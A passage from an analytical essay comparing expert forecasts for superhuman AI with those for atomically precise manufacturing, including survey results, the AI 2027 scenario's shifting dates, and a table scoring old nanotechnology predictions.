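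The 2042 median is indirect evidence that AI researchers do not regard atomic precision as necessary. None of the AI Impacts questions mentions APM, but few people expect it by 2042, so a researcher who expects machines to be able to do every task by then must expect them to do so on something like today's chips.

### Dates for machines that exceed people

The AI Impacts question about tasks is close to a question about superhuman machine intelligence, since the machines have to do better than human workers. It is stricter in that it includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper, but they only have to beat workers in general, not the best in each field.

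Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after machines reached that point. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans" in all professions within two years, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty, which would be by 2077 if machines reach the earlier milestone in 2047. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 had expected much the same. They gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later.

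Only one forecaster in any of these collections explicitly put nanotechnology before superhuman machine intelligence. For its fiftieth anniversary in 2006, *New Scientist* asked 70 scientists to look fifty years ahead, and the Foresight Institute's *Brilliant Minds forecast nanotechnology* quotes several of the answers. Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize, said that computers mainly push electrons around in two dimensions. He expected them to use light and electron spin as well, inside "three-dimensional, self-assembling structures", after which "machines with superhuman intelligence will become common". He did not explain why these structures would lead to such machines. His forecast also did not require atomically precise manufacturing (APM), since a structure can assemble itself without a machine placing each part.

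In a poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined superintelligence as a system that would considerably surpass the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6 per cent of respondents thought it already existed, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 per cent thought it might take more than 25. Some 22 per cent believed that artificial general intelligence, roughly the level of a well-trained person across many tasks, already existed.

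According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6 per cent of respondents thought that superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for general intelligence. This is the best sign in any of the polls that researchers see surpassing human intelligence as a separate and harder problem. The breakthrough could equally be new hardware or a new way of learning, and the figures do not separate the two. With 103 respondents, each percentage could be off by several points.

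People close to the leading companies have given some of the earliest dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system that could "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets this beside a more cautious forecast from August 2025, in which experts and practised forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective computing power for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Both forecasts could prove accurate because they concern different events. A system able to build its successor might still have to wait for chips and electricity.

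The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, show how quickly such dates can move. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that they later moved fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an update from his group, dated November 2026 and titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a date that moves out by years and then back again within twenty months mostly reflects recent news.

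### How the old forecasts have done

Several dates have now passed, and the forecasts about molecular computers have done badly.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: a nanocomputer | 1995 | 2010 | Missed |
| Drexler: molecular-sized devices, a million supercomputers in a pocket | 1993 | about 2015 | Missed |
| Drexler: a nanocomputer | 1995 | 2017 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: brain-level processing for $1,000 | 1999 | about 2020 | Missed, by a factor of about 200 on his own figure |
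| Bainbridge's contributors: instant access to needed information anywhere | 2005 | 2015 | Mostly right |
| Bainbridge's contributors: a portable AI adviser for many people | 2005 | 2025 | Mostly right |

Drexler's prediction was far off. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 did about 10^11 operations a second, and a good phone in 2015 did roughly the same, so people had one such supercomputer in their pocket instead of the million he had expected. An H100 chip matches about ten thousand of those supercomputers, but it draws 700 watts, which is too much for a phone. A modern switch uses hundreds of times the energy of a typical molecular vibration.

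Whether Hall's prediction and Drexler's 2017 date were right depends a little on what counts as a nanocomputer. The five people polled almost certainly meant a computer built from molecular parts, which nobody has made. Chips already had features a few hundred nanometres wide in 1995, and a poll about shrinking them another tenfold would hardly have produced answers as late as 2100. Under a looser definition, ordinary chips could count, since their transistors had parts only tens of nanometres wide by 2010, and so could a small computer that researchers built from carbon nanotubes in 2013.

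Kurzweil came closer than the table suggests. In 2020, a graphics card at about his price did roughly 10^14 operations a second. That is 1/200 of the 2 × 10^16 he thought was needed to match the brain, but a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 could still prove right.

Bainbridge's contributors did much better on information technology. A portable personal AI adviser was a bold idea in 2005, and many people now use one on their phones. The contributors also wanted it to understand its owner's emotions, and whether current advisers do is harder to judge. On genetics, the contributors were too cautious about sequencing. They thought it would be technically and economically possible to read each person's genetic code by 2035, but the price had already fallen to around $1,000 by 2015. They also expected this to bring a full understanding of how genes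 affect human performance, which it has not. Their forecasts for molecular motors (2040) and molecular machines (2050) are not yet due.

Only the early dates in the table can have failed so far, so the table does not show that everyone was too optimistic about molecular machines. Smalley's date of 2100 cannot fail until 2101, and he might turn out to have been too pessimistic. But the people most confident of the technology were wrong about its timing by at least a decade or so, and Drexler was wrong in much the same way twice.

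AI researchers have usually, but not always, moved their dates earlier. Of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in later rounds of the survey put 15 further away and 3 nearer. The sharp change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and could fine-tune a language model (adjust it with further training). AI agents were already doing all the engineering for research projects by July 2026, so those forecasts look more likely to be too late than too early.

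The participants at the Oxford conference also made a forecast that could be checked within a month. Their median estimate was a 64.5 per cent chance that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, and it won. One result is very little evidence of how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2050.

### Which is likely to come first

Bainbridge's contributors expected useful molecular machines decades before a machine that equals the brain. Wilczek had a similar order in mind, and most versions of the claim that nanotechnology leads to superhuman intelligence follow it too. More recent forecasts reverse that order. AI researchers in 2024 gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2042, while Snodin's median for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible at all, was 2110. The comparison is rough because different people answered different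 questions, but the gap is 68 years, so the estimates could be off by decades without changing the order.

If APM did arrive first, it would probably speed up AI development. Snodin thought it very plausible that better and cheaper computers would lead to earlier transformative AI, and he guessed that this might happen before APM's other large effects, such as new weapons. The effect would be larger if AI companies were held back because they couldn't afford more chips than if they needed new ideas.

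If AI arrives first, it might bring APM forward instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute on the dangers of AI, make a strong version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point to living cells as proof that molecular machinery can work, and expect that a superintelligence could develop its own far sooner than human scientists, because it would think much faster and learn more from each experiment. AI already designs proteins and has begun to operate scanning probes, so it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that AI will help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that, if present trends continue, AI could reach research level across specialised scientific fields in the next few years, though experts disagree about how soon.

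Critics doubt that a lack of thinking is what holds the work back. The reader who challenged Snodin argued that simulations of molecules take too much computing time, and are not accurate enough, to replace many of the steps. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes roughly a thousand times as long for ten times as many atoms. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, made a broader point about scenarios like *AI 2027*. Antena 3 quotes him as saying that people are beginning to recognise the "enormous inertia" of the real world, which will delay any complete change in society.

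The disagreement is about how much of the remaining work on APM consists of waiting for experiments, a share nobody has measured. Faster thinking cannot shorten that wait. If people alone would need 100 years and a tenth of that time is waiting, the fastest possible thinker would still need ten years.

Snodin's multiplication shows how much depends on this. He invited readers to put in their own numbers, and his 16 per cent for transformative AI by 2040 now looks low. The 2024 survey implies something like 45 per cent for machines that can do every task by then, which is a more demanding milestone. With that figure the product becomes:

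0.45 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

The chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 with no transformative AI before it must shrink at the same time, because AI has not yet come in fewer of the possible futures. If the 1 to 2 per cent falls in proportion, it drops to around 1 per cent, and AI-made nanotechnology becomes about nine times as likely as nanotechnology that arrives without transformative AI first. Someone who agrees with the critics might replace the 40 per cent with 5 per cent. The product is then about 1 per cent, and the two cases are equally unlikely.

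But AI probably comes first even on the critics' numbers. Slow experiments would delay APM whether people or machines ran them, so they are no reason to expect APM before AI, though they do affect how long after AI it would arrive.

The view that AI will come first has gained ground mainly because AI has advanced while nanotechnology has hardly moved. At the Oxford conference in 2011, a respondent was asked what would convince him or her that human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. The respondent listed several signs, including AI mathematicians as good as the best humans and a confident expectation that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would arrive within two years. Fifteen years later, AI had solved every problem in a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the most advanced published work on mechanosynthesis, researchers had placed eighteen carbon atoms,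 and no survey suggests that experts expect Drexler's factories even within twenty years.
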